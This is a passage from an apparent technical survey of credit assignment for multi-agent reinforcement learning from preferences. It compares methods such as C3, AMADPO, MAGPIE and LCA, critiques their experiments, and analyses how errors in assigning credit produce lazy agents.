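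*The Trace Is the State* proposes a more precise method, C3, which asks what a particular message was worth instead of what the agent's presence was worth. It restores everything the team had written before that message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the agents downstream finish the task after each one. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average final score after alternative $j$, and each of $m$ alternatives gets equally many runs, the credit is

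$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k.$$

The later agents can respond to the new message, so their responses count as part of its effect, whereas a difference reward holds every teammate's action fixed. Deshmukh and colleagues make a similar change to the aristocrat utility for agents that act in sequence, by subtracting the reward expected given only the earlier agents' actions.

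C3's estimate is unbiased if the restored text contains everything that affects what happens next. Random components can be drawn again, which adds noise. But restoring the text doesn't restore the situation if an agent has changed an outside database or a robot has moved a real box.

The C3 experiments compared running a counterfactual with predicting its outcome. Both methods ranked alternative messages in a team of two, and the rankings were checked against 16 fresh runs per alternative. With four runs per alternative, C3 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data didn't close the gap. This is direct evidence that a learned model can be bad at ranking the counterfactuals on which credit depends.

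In training, C3 used a tree of two plans with four answers each, so it wrote 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate attempts. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 under two limits on message length:

| Method | Accuracy, 512 tokens (%) | Accuracy, 2,048 tokens (%) | Training tokens with the longer limit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 88.5 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 191.9 |
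| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 213.6 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 120.0 |

C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO under the short limit is statistically solid, with five training runs per method, but it probably reflects less improvement in reasoning than it appears to. With the longer limit, the untrained team already scored higher than any trained team did with the short one, and C3's lead shrank to half a point. Much of the gain under the short limit may therefore come from learning to fit an answer into 512 tokens. MAGRPO's score of 89.0 is also from before its training collapsed, after which it scored 1.9. The saving in tokens is clearer, with C3 using 37% fewer than MAPPO.

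Even with re-running, credit can still be hard to measure in long chains, because some messages hardly affect the outcome. The noise in C3's estimates depends on the number of runs per message, not the number of agents. For the first message in a chain of two agents, the published variances imply that about one run per alternative reduces the noise to the size of the differences between alternatives. For the first message in a chain of ten, which only restates the problem, this would take about 65 runs per alternative.

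### Comparing re-runs instead of scoring them

CCPO and C3 both rely on a terminal score that a program computes by checking the final answer. The preference setting has no such score. Many methods exist for counterfactual credit and for preference learning in teams, but no published study appears to compute difference rewards, COMA advantages or Shapley shares from a team reward fitted to comparisons, or to credit agents by comparing re-runs.

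A few works come close to computing counterfactual credit from a team reward learned from preferences. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2022 method that computes Shapley-based advantages from trained models of the reward and the environment. It also notes that learning values for many groups of agents has made such methods unstable. Xia and Herrmann compute COMA-style credit separately for each of several objectives, but their "preferences" are weights on those objectives, not comparisons between trajectories. Mu and colleagues learn from comparisons, and they penalise an agent's reward model when the segment its own teacher prefers lowers the estimated return of all the agents. But they train the team with QMIX, without a counterfactual step.

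Team comparisons could replace the terminal score directly. Suppose agent 1 has two alternative plans, X and Y, and the team finishes the task four times after each. The judge sees four pairs of complete runs, each with one run from X and one from Y, and picks the better run in each pair. If X wins three of the four, its credit is $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$, and Y's is −0.25. With more alternatives, we could fit a Bradley-Terry score for each and subtract the average. The judge never has to assess an individual agent, but the runs in each pair start from the same point and differ only in agent 1's plan and its consequences. The team actually carries out both runs, so no model has to predict the outcome of an unseen joint action.

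A plan with a higher average reward can still have a lower win rate. Suppose plan X always earns 1, while plan Y earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Y has the higher expected reward, 2, but a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model will prefer the run from X about 58% of the time, because Y usually earns 0. If the aim is to maximise expected reward, it is better to fit a reward model to the comparisons, score each finished run, and average the scores. This again depends on a learned model, but the model scores complete runs that the team has produced instead of edited ones.

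Asking a judge for every comparison would be expensive or slow. C3's tree of two plans with four answers each needs 4 comparisons between the plans and 12 among the answers, or 16 per problem. Its main experiment went through 7,500 problems five times, which would require 600,000 comparisons. These would cost about $670 at the price Bui and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's labels on StarCraft battles, or take people about 670 hours at four seconds each. A design with fewer comparisons would send the judge only some of the re-runs, refit the reward model to the judge's answers, and use the model to score the rest. The judge's answers would also cover joint actions that ordinary recordings lack, such as agent 2 pressing its switch alone.

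## Adding labels about individual agents

Re-running a team can show how much one agent's actions contributed, but only if the task can restart from the same point. With a fixed set of recordings, the remaining option is to ask the judge about the agents directly. This requires more answers, and the judge must be able to tell what each agent contributed.

### When the team label misleads

In the opening example, robot 2 carries one box in recording A and two in recording B, but the judge prefers A. This is a *global-local inconsistency*, meaning that an agent behaved better in the trajectory that was worse for the team. A method that imitates the preferred recording and avoids the other will train robot 2 to carry fewer boxes. Kou and colleagues expect such cases wherever recordings come from people of different skill, for example when each robot has its own human operator.

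The problem gets worse as teams grow. Suppose each agent's contribution varies from recording to recording, independently of its teammates' and by the same amount, following a normal distribution. If the judge always picks the recording with the larger total, the chance that a given agent did worse in the winning recording is

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 25% in a team of two, 35% in a team of five and 40% in a team of ten. The team label is still right about each agent more often than it is wrong, so enough comparisons would average the errors out.

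Errors in assigning credit don't average out if the agents' efforts trade off against each other. If robot 2 works hardest whenever its more productive teammate rests, most of the winning recordings will show robot 2 idle, and more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce the false conclusion that its idleness helps the team. Labeling robot 2 separately corrects this error, even with the same recordings.

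### What to compare, and what it costs

The earliest method of this kind for teams is Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (DPM). It combines preferences between trajectories with preferences between individual agents' contributions, and collects both from language models (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024). Kang and colleagues report large improvements over their baselines in StarCraft. According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o produces the individual labels by ranking the agents' actions against each other at every time step. GPT-4o needs a detailed written description of each environment to do this.

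With $N$ agents and segments of $T$ steps, that makes $2T \times \binom{N}{2}$ comparisons for each pair of segments. Kou and colleagues instead compare each agent only with itself, asking in which of the two segments it did better. Another option is to mark each agent in a recording as good or lazy. For five agents and 100 steps, the number of answers is:

| What the judge does | Answers per pair | Answers for 500 pairs |
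|---|---|---|
| Compares the two teams | 1 | 500 |
| Compares each agent with itself across the pair | 5 | 2,500 |
| Marks each agent in each recording as good or lazy | 10 | 5,000 |
| Compares every two teammates at every step | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

At four seconds per answer, a person would need less than three hours to give 2,500 answers and about 1,100 hours to give a million. The last row somewhat overstates the work DPM requires, because a judge who ranks all five agents at once gives only 200 rankings per pair. If a language model is the judge, the cost may not matter much, since a million answers at a tenth of a cent each would cost about $1,000.

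The labels that take more work to collect also contain more information. A ranking of the agents at step 40 shows which were useful at that step, but a single answer about robot 2's whole segment doesn't show which of its 100 actions mattered.

Both kinds of individual label leave part of the reward undetermined. If the judge compares only teammates within a step, adding the same amount to every agent's reward at that step changes none of the answers, so you can't tell from the labels whether the step went well. Team labels help here, because the addition changes the team's total. If the judge compares each agent only with itself, adding a constant to all of robot 1's rewards changes none of the answers. Team labels don't help with this, because the constant appears in both recordings and cancels. The reward model may then rate robot 1 far above robot 2 in every recording without evidence.

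### AMADPO: from two kinds of label to a policy

Kou and colleagues' method, Agent-aware Multi-Agent Direct Preference Optimization (AMADPO), starts with a *preference predictor*, a network that gives each observation-action pair a score $\rho(o, a)$. These scores are used in the Bradley-Terry model where other methods use rewards, but no agent trains to maximise them.

Each labelled pair has a team label and one label per agent. The predictor combines all the agents' scores to predict the team label, and uses agent $i$'s scores alone to predict agent $i$'s label. Its loss is the sum

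$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{team}} + \lambda_l \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where each term is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda_l$, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the individual labels. In the experiments, the predictor is MAPT, the transformer with attention over agents and time.

The trained predictor then labels new pairs of segments with team preferences and gives every agent in them a total score $\rho(\sigma_i)$. A *softmax* turns the scores within one segment into positive weights that add up to 1:

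$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{\rho(\sigma_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho(\sigma_j)/\tau}}.$$

A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the agents with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it evenly.

The last stage trains the policies without a reward. It adapts *direct preference optimisation*, a method from language-model training that makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each agent, AMADPO measures the distance between the policy and a recorded segment as

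$$d(\pi_i, \sigma_i) = -\frac{\alpha}{T} \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}{\mu_i(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})},$$

where $\mu_i$ is a copy of the recorded behaviour and $\alpha$ a constant. The distance is small if the policy makes the recorded actions likely. The team's distance is the weighted sum $D(\sigma) = \sum_i \omega_i\, d(\pi_i, \sigma_i)$. With $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the other, the loss simplifies to

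$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \log\Big(1 + \lambda_p\, e^{D(\sigma^+) - D(\sigma^-)}\Big).$$

Kou and colleagues include $\lambda_p$, a constant between 0 and 1, to penalise policies that stray from the preferred segment. It can't do that in this formula, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two distances. A policy that moves away from both segments still lowers the loss if it moves away from the rejected one faster. A smaller $\lambda_p$ only makes training ease off sooner.

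### Why AMADPO reverses the weights

Reducing this loss pushes each agent towards its actions in the preferred segment and away from its actions in the rejected one, with a strength set by the agent's weight. In the rejected segment, the softmax would give most of the weight to the best agent, so the method would push hardest against the actions most worth keeping. AMADPO therefore reverses the sign of the scores in that segment, so that the worst agents get the most weight.

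Kou and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 do well in the preferred segment and badly in the other, and agent 3 does the opposite. If good conduct scores 2, poor conduct scores 0 and $\tau$ is 1, the weights are:

| | Pull towards conduct in preferred segment | Push from conduct in rejected segment, not reversed | Push from conduct in rejected segment, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
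| Agents 1 and 2, each | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Agent 3 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, every entry would be 0.33. Reversal cuts the push against agent 3's good conduct from 0.79 to 0.06, but agent 3 still moves slightly towards its poor conduct and away from its good conduct. Kou and colleagues say that the method learns from good agents in both segments, but this overstates what it does with a single pair, because no positive weight can reverse the direction of a push. AMADPO learns little from agent 3's good work in the rejected segment unless that segment is preferred in another comparison.

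The individual labels compare robot 2's behavior across recordings, but its weight depends on how its score compares with its teammate's in the same recording. In the opening example, suppose each box adds 0.5 to a robot's score. In recording A, which the judge prefers, the robots score 2.5 and 0.5, so robot 2 gets a weight of 0.12. In recording B their scores are equal, so robot 2 gets a weight of 0.5 whether or not the weights are reversed. Training therefore pushes robot 2 away from carrying two boxes as hard as it would without individual labels.

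That comparison also brings back the problem of constants. Suppose a team has two Stalkers and three Zealots, two kinds of StarCraft unit, and all five have the same score and a weight of 0.20. If the predictor adds 1 to every Zealot's score, a version that averages over agents predicts every label as before, but the weights become 0.27 for each Zealot and 0.10 for each Stalker. Mu and colleagues object to comparing agents with different jobs, but AMADPO's weights still depend on such comparisons, although its labels avoid them.

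A more direct design would have the predictor choose a preferred segment for each agent separately. Robot 1 would then shift towards its behavior in A, and robot 2 towards its behavior in B. The individual labels already contain the information this requires, but Kou and colleagues didn't test this design.

### AMADPO in StarCraft

Kou and colleagues built datasets in which inconsistency is common. They saved policies at different stages of training and sorted them into poor, medium and good. In the lower-quality dataset for a five-agent map, for example, one to three agents have medium policies and the rest have poor ones. If the segment with more medium agents always wins and ties are split evenly, the team label is wrong for roughly 31% of the agents whose quality differs between the two segments. The higher-quality datasets mix good and poor policies.

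Each of the 24 datasets has 500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled pairs. A scripted teacher assigns the team labels using the true reward. It assigns the individual labels using the quality of the policy that controlled each agent, so an agent with a medium policy is preferred to the same agent with a poor one, even in a segment where the medium policy played badly. A judge who only watched the recordings would not have that information.

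CPL and DPPO, the closest rivals, are single-agent methods that also train policies directly from preferences, and Kou and colleagues adapted them to teams. Averaging the published returns over the 24 datasets gives:

| Method | Average return | Datasets where AMADPO did better |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recordings | 5.3 | 24 |
| ICQ on the Preference Transformer's reward | 5.5 | 21 |
| DPPO | 6.1 | 23 |
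| CPL | 7.1 | 21 |
| ICQ on the true reward | 8.9 | 19 |
| AMADPO | 9.6 | – |

Training on the true reward still wins on five datasets across four maps. Its largest lead is 17.7 to 12.6, on a map with three kinds of unit. AMADPO leads by less than half a point in seven of its 19 wins.

AMADPO can beat ICQ without using the true reward, but it had information that ICQ lacked. Both had information about how well the team did, and AMADPO also had labels showing which individual agents had the better policies. Their learning algorithms differ too. As Kou and colleagues describe them, CPL and DPPO use only team labels, and methods of that type mostly can't use unlabelled pairs.

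The reversal has the clearest experimental support:

| Dataset | Reversed weights | Weights not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m, Low | 9.46 | 6.82 |
| 8m_vs_9m, Medium | 11.3 | 7.86 |
| MMM2, Low | 6.85 | 4.78 |
| MMM2, Medium | 8.92 | 7.01 |

The average is 9.1 with reversal and 6.6 without. CPL also averages 6.6 on these four datasets, so the reversal seems to account for the whole advantage over CPL.

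However, the published tables contradict each other. The full method's return on the lower-quality 8m_vs_9m dataset is 8.55 in the main results, 9.46 in the reversal test and 8.37 in a test of two distance measures. On the lower-quality MMM2 dataset, the corresponding returns are 6.58, 6.85 and 3.56. In the test of distance measures, the column for the alternative measure repeats the four numbers from the "not reversed" column above, with the two for MMM2 swapped. At least one of these tables is wrong, and they don't show which experiment produced the repeated numbers. If those numbers came from the distance test, there is no evidence left for reversal.

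The temperature also matters more than Kou and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust to it within a narrow range. On the lower-quality 8m_vs_9m dataset, the return rises from 5.44 at $\tau = 0.5$ to 8.58 at $\tau = 2$, where the weights are more even.

The experiments omit the most important test, which is to set $\lambda_l$ to zero and measure how well AMADPO works without individual labels. The results favour the complete method, but they don't show how much of its performance depends on those labels.

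### One teacher for each agent

Mu and colleagues drop the team label. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own teacher, who compares segments by how well that agent did its job. The theory assumes that when only one agent changes its policy, its teacher prefers the new segment if and only if the team's expected return has gone up. This is a strong assumption, because a teacher who meets it has already solved the credit assignment problem.

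In the experiments, Mu and colleagues solve it by hand. One task is a three-stage phone production line in which each agent sets the speed of its own stage. Running a stage faster finishes more phones but uses more energy and can overfill the next stage's buffer. The rule that stands in for the first agent's teacher uses that stage's efficiency, the whole line's output, and overflows at both its own stage and the next. Somebody who can write that rule knows how the first stage affects the others and could probably have written a reward.

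With such teachers, MAGPIE performs nearly as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, on the production line and in three small benchmark tasks. The rules fit the tasks well enough that removing a term meant to prevent conflicts between individual and team goals makes little difference.

MAGPIE also outperforms MAPT and an ordinary model of team preferences, but we can learn very little from this comparison. To simulate an overloaded judge, Mu and colleagues gave these two methods a random team label whenever the agents' individual preferences conflicted. With three agents whose preferences are independent and evenly split, that would make three quarters of the team labels random. A fair test would derive the team labels from the true team reward, which the experimenters had.

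### A language model that takes each agent's side

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, use a language model to judge single actions. Their method, LLM-guided Credit Assignment (LCA), is meant to solve a *cancellation problem*. Suppose two robots must each press a switch to open a door, and in one step robot 1 moves towards its switch while robot 2 moves away from its own. A judge who compares the team's situation before and after the step has no clear reason to prefer either. If the judgements are split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model learns a difference of zero between the two situations, and neither robot gets any feedback.

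LCA asks about each robot separately. It describes the situation with one robot as "ego" and the other as "teammate", and asks the language model whether the ego robot's action helped the team. If it did, the later state ranks above the earlier one for that robot. Here robot 1's ranking would favour the new state and robot 2's the old one. A network $\sigma_i$ learns from these rankings to score situations from agent $i$'s point of view, and the agent's reward is the change in score:

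$$r_i = \sigma_i(o_i') - \sigma_i(o_i).$$

Agents with the same job can share one network. If we ignore discounting, an agent's rewards over an episode add up to its final score minus its first, so it can't gain reward by going round in circles. Lin and colleagues weaken this protection with one exception, which gives an agent zero reward when it stands still. The agent can wait without penalty while a teammate's mistake lowers its score, then get a reward when it moves and the score recovers.

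The prompt tells the language model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. Without this assumption, each robot might wait to see which switch the other chooses, or learn to do the work of a lazy partner. The assumption would also help with the heavy box that needs both robots. Lifting alone achieves nothing, so a reward based on results gives robot 1 no reason to start. A judge that assumes robot 2 will help can approve of robot 1's attempt. However, robot 1 will then get approval for waiting at the box even when robot 2 is broken.

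When the agents' jobs depend on each other, the prompt has to describe the dependencies. In one task, an orange agent clears rubble and a green agent heals victims. The prompt lists which rubble blocks the way to which room, and includes the rule that the green agent goes first to victims it can already reach. These details are a good part of the solution. The language model also gets a description of the team's goal and its main steps, taken from the moments in a completed run when the team earned a reward.

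The experiments cover three tasks, with three training runs for each method:

| Task | Agents | Ranked pairs of states | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 2, same job | 4,400 | 250,000 |
| Victim-Rubble | 2, different jobs | 2,000 for each agent | 210,000 |
| Pistonball, pushing a ball to the left | 5, same job | 1,000 | 18,000 |

In Two-Switch, rankings from GPT-4o or from a hand-written rule led to the best possible return, faster than MAPPO, QMIX or VDN trained on the environment's own rewards. Rankings from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, failed. In Victim-Rubble, rankings from every source worked, and GPT-4o's led to slightly faster learning than the hand-written rule's. The rule always sent the orange agent to the blocking rubble first, even when it was passing other rubble that it would have to clear later. In Pistonball, both Llama models and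 the rule worked well, while GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics.

These results show that a language model's knowledge of a task can speed up learning. They don't test the cancellation problem, because none of the other methods had that knowledge. The right control would be to have the same language model rank the team's states as a whole and give both agents the resulting reward. The comparison also stops early for QMIX and VDN, which improve much faster after a few hundred thousand steps.

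One Victim-Rubble episode in the appendix suggests that LCA's credit isn't purely individual. The green agent gets a negative reward when its teammate makes important progress and it does nothing special itself. Lin and colleagues see this as a way to discourage laziness. It may be, but an agent's reward shouldn't fall because a teammate did well.

### Asking the same question four times

Lin and colleagues use variation in a language model's answers to the same question to measure its uncertainty. If the model judges a pair correctly with probability $q$, a network trained on its repeated answers learns a score difference of about $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This difference is 1.39 when $q$ is 0.8, 0.85 when $q$ is 0.7 and 0 when the model is guessing, so rewards are smaller where the model is less certain.

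They tested this by flipping some of the hand-written rule's rankings, to imitate judges with 80% or 70% accuracy, and comparing one answer per pair with four. Four answers gave faster learning and higher returns in all three tasks. The effect was largest in Two-Switch, where four answers at 80% accuracy led to the best possible return. At 70% accuracy, one answer per pair failed, while four produced some useful policies.

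Simple probability explains most of this. With four independent answers at 80% accuracy, the majority is wrong in 3% of pairs and tied in 15%. At 70% accuracy, it is wrong in 8% and tied in 26%. But the artificial errors were independent, whereas a language model that misinterprets the task will repeat its mistake. Asking again can correct random errors, but not a consistent error about how a piston moves a ball. When a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B provided the answers, using two per pair instead of one raised the return in Two-Switch to the best possible, while Pistonball had little room left for improvement.

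In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea to teams of language models. They expressed each agent's credit in words and used it to revise that agent's policy, which was also written in words. They report that the agents learn from fewer attempts.

### Feedback about single agents during training

The methods so far learn a team's behaviour from scratch or from recordings, but feedback about individuals can also correct a team that already works. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with five unmanned boats that had learned to defend an island against five attackers. They marked each boat in an episode as good or lazy. The reward model treats every pair of one good and one lazy boat as a comparison that the good boat wins, so an episode with two lazy boats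 gives six comparisons, and an episode in which every boat is lazy gives none.

The marks followed three criteria: staying inside a circle, not crossing another boat's path, and taking one attacker each. The first table column below gives the accuracy of a reward model that learned from feedback about the whole team:

| Criterion | Accuracy, team feedback (%) | Accuracy, feedback per boat (%) | Boats' compliance before and after fine-tuning (%) |
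|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the circle | 99.9 | 99.9 | 67.7 → 72.4 |
| Not crossing paths | 80.6 | 99.3 | 38.6 → 45.0 |
| One attacker each | 84.0 | 94.7 | 51.6 → 59.9 |

Feedback per boat helped most with the two criteria that involve more than one boat. It also tolerated errors fairly well, with accuracy on crossing paths still at 95.0% when 10% of the marks were wrong. Although the reward model was nearly perfect, the boats' behaviour improved by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Their success in defending the island stayed at about 85% with the circle rule and rose by 3 or 4 points with the other two. These results required a careful balance between the learned reward and the original one. When the learned reward had at least 25 times the weight of the original, the boats stopped defending the island.

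Despite the title, a script written by ChatGPT marked the boats, not people. The same script then measured the boats' compliance. Kim and colleagues left team feedback out of the fine-tuning, so the study shows that feedback on each boat produces a more accurate reward model, but it doesn't show that the boats behave better as a result. The reward model learned from 10,000 episodes, for which a person would have to give 50,000 marks.

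People did take part in *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and gave far less feedback. *M3HF* trained three agents to make salads in Overcooked and paused training at most five times to show a person videos of the team. A comment could be as simple as "the red chef should be responsible for the onion". GPT-4o assigned each comment to one agent or to all of them, and turned it into a reward by filling in a template. In this example, the red chef loses reward in proportion to its distance from the onion.

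A sentence like that contains much more information than a choice between two recordings, because it names the agent, the object and the mistake. But the designer has to supply the templates, and a chef with this reward alone would stay next to the onion forever. M3HF limits the damage by reducing the weight of older comments over time. It also lowers the weight of the newest comment if the team's score on the original task didn't improve.

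In a kitchen with a dividing wall and a three-ingredient salad recipe, the full M3HF method had an average return of 102.7. The return was 68.7 without the weight adjustment and 43.1 when feedback was given only at the start. In a separate comparison with the same kitchen and recipe, M3HF had a return of 164.8, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both M3HF figures are well above the 27.4 that the same algorithm reached without human feedback in that comparison.

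When the comments falsely said that the agents had finished their salads and had nothing to improve, the team performed only slightly worse than the version without feedback. This tolerance of false praise depends on the original reward, which shows when a comment has made things worse.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It watched the same videos but gave vague advice, such as to improve coordination, which helped little. The person had pointed out that the cooks were using the wrong ingredients and had to chop and mix them before serving. Current models are much stronger, so this result is better evidence of what kind of comment helps than of what a model can see today.

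### Can a judge see who contributed?

A judge can see an agent's *conduct* in a recording, such as whether a boat left its circle. The judge can't see the agent's *contribution*, which is the difference it made to the result, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, when robot 1 clears an aisle so that robot 2 can pass, robot 1 carries fewer boxes than usual. A judge who compares only robot 1's behavior in two recordings may well prefer the one in which it left the aisle blocked. The label for robot 1 would then be wrong even though the team label is right.

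The same thing happens in teams of language models, where reading one agent's messages isn't enough to judge its contribution. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's contribution depends on where its text ends up and how later agents use it, so a correct calculation that nobody reads contributes nothing.

Research on failures in such teams gives the best measurements of how hard the judgement is. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems, each log annotated with the agent and step responsible. The best of three automated methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Strong reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, weren't accurate enough to be useful either. Newer models may do better. *A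 Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because a judge that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent if that agent acted several times.

One common error is to mistake a symptom for a cause. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes this error to judges' reliance on correlations. The agent that hands in a wrong answer is easy to spot, but it may have worked correctly from a wrong number it got from a teammate.

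Part of the difficulty comes from asking which single agent caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the first step after which every possible continuation fails, and holds the agent that acted there responsible. Suppose agent 1's mistake cuts the chance of success from 90% to 5%, and agent 2's later mistake cuts it from 5% to zero. Under this definition, only agent 2 is responsible, although agent 1 caused most of the loss. A training signal should reflect both losses in proportion to their size, which a label naming only one agent can't do.

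Judges with a stake in the result add another bias. In an experiment on shared decisions, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that people claimed more credit for joint successes than blame for joint failures, and that language models showed less of this bias. The people were judging themselves, so the finding doesn't apply to outside observers, but it is a reason not to let robot operators label their own robots.

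Individual labels can be worth having even if they are imperfect. Under the assumptions of the first calculation in this section, the team label alone is right about a given agent 65% of the time in a team of five and 60% in a team of ten. If a judge of individual agents is less accurate than that, their labels provide a weaker signal than the team label at five or ten times the price. None of the studies above measured this accuracy with human judges. Researchers could measure it cheaply before buying thousands of labels. They could swap one agent's policy for a worse one in a few dozen recordings, run the team again from the same starting points, and check how often the judge's opinion of that agent agrees with the change in the team's result.

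## How credit errors produce lazy agents and free-riding

A reward model can predict nearly every team preference correctly and still train one agent to stop working. Whether this happens depends on how the agent's training signal for working compares with its signal for idling.

Suppose robot 2 repeatedly decides whether to carry a box or stand still. It carries with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts. If $\Delta$ is the average signal for carrying minus the average signal for standing still, the policy gradient is

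$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

A positive gradient makes robot 2 work more often, and a negative one makes it work less. Each box is worth 1 to the team, and the effort of carrying it counts as −0.2 for the robot, for example because an engineer has added an energy penalty. With correct credit, $\Delta$ is $1 - 0.2 = +0.8$. If robot 2 works half the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and the gradient is +0.20. The other gradients in this section also assume $p = 0.5$ unless stated otherwise.

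### Work that earns no learned reward

When the two robots always worked in step, weights of $(2,0)$ fitted the judge's answers as well as the true weights of $(1,1)$. Training on the wrong weights has these results:

| | Both robots carry a box | Robot 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| True output | 2 | 1 |
| Model's score | 2 | 2 |
| Robot 2's learned reward minus its effort | −0.2 | 0 |
| True output minus both robots' effort | 1.6 | 0.8 |

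Robot 2 gains 0.2 by stopping, so $\Delta$ is −0.2 and the gradient is −0.05. That is a quarter as strong as the correct push towards work, but it always pushes robot 2 towards stopping. With a learning rate of 1, robot 2 goes from working 50% of the time to 5% in about 125 updates. Training both robots on the model's total doesn't help.

The model may instead get the total right but credit robot 1 with the boxes that robot 2 carries. $\Delta$ is then −0.2 if robot 2 trains on its own share, but +0.8 if it trains on the total.

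Without an effort cost, $\Delta$ would be 0 and the learned reward wouldn't push robot 2 towards working or idling. Other parts of the algorithm would then determine its behavior. An entropy bonus would pull it towards working half the time, while a penalty for moving away from the starting policy would keep it close to whatever it did before training. With that penalty, an agent that started out idle would stay idle even though the learned reward didn't favor idleness.

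The less robot 2 works, the longer it also takes to recover from the error. If researchers correct the weights when robot 2 works 5% of the time, the gradient is only +0.038, and getting back to 50% takes about 31 updates. If robot 2 works 0.1% of the time, it takes about 1,270 updates.

### Reward for a teammate's work

*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes laziness as badly behaved agents receiving positive rewards for their teammates' good behaviour. Such rewards allow free-riding, but they don't by themselves teach an agent to idle. If robot 2 gets an extra 1 whenever robot 1 delivers a box, it gets that reward whether it carries or stands still, so $\Delta$ is still +0.8. Li and colleagues object that a shared reward gives a redundant agent a "spurious positive update". This happens in a single successful attempt,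 but over many attempts the updates for the agent's different actions cancel.

Credit errors do harm when the model assigns the teammate's reward to something robot 2 does. Suppose that in every recording, robot 2 stands beside the shelf for one step each time robot 1 delivers a box. The comparisons then determine only the combined value of a delivery and a step beside the shelf, which is 1. A model that splits this equally gives robot 2 a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends there. If carrying a box takes ten steps, robot 2 receives a reward of 0.8 for carrying a box and 5 for standing beside the shelf for the same time. $\Delta$ is then −4.2 and the gradient is −1.05, which is about five times as large as the correct gradient and has the opposite sign.

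Using the shared total doesn't solve this either, because it includes the 5. The judge has to see recordings in which robot 2 stands beside the shelf while robot 1 delivers nothing.

In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) detect lazy agents by estimating the causal relation between each agent's observations and the team reward, then penalise them. They report that this improves the team's performance and the agents' individual abilities. The method could still miss this error, because a robot beside the shelf sees every delivery, so its observations are closely related to the team reward.

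### Clumsy exploration

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) coined the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, and their explanation doesn't require any error in the reward. One agent learns something useful first, and the other agent's attempts to learn then interfere with it. In an example they take from Matthew Hausknecht's 2016 thesis, a two-player football team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots usually lead to worse results than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

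Suppose robot 2 is still learning to use a narrow aisle. An attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and adds a box. Otherwise robot 2 blocks robot 1 and costs the team a box. On the shared reward,

$$\Delta = q - (1-q) - 0.2 = 2q - 1.2.$$

At a success rate of 10%, $\Delta$ is −1.0 and the gradient is −0.25. Robot 2 learns to stay out of the aisle unless it succeeds at least 60% of the time, but it can't reach that rate without practice.

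Whether robot 2 gives up depends on how fast it improves. Suppose it starts with a 10% success rate and tries half the time, with a learning rate of 1. If each attempt raises its success rate by 10 percentage points, its attempt rate falls to about 16% and then recovers. If each attempt adds only 2 points, the attempt rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before robot 2 was good enough for it to recover, so in practice robot 2 gives up.

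Rewarding robot 2 only for its own boxes lowers the threshold for trying from 60% to 20%, because the boxes that robot 1 loses no longer count. Robot 2 then keeps trying at a success rate of 30%, even though each attempt loses the team an average of 0.4 boxes, before counting effort.

Agents in larger teams have to cope with more exploration by their teammates. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses this as the "alter-exploration problem", in which one agent's exploratory actions affect how the others learn. If each of ten agents independently explores 10% of the time, at least one is exploring in about 65% of steps.

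Sunehag and colleagues tested two agents in small mazes where each could see only a few squares. They ran nine network designs ten times on each of seven tasks, for 50,000 episodes. In one experiment, a central learner that controlled both agents left one active and the other lazy. This learner doesn't have to divide the reward between separate learners, so an error in that division can't have caused the laziness.

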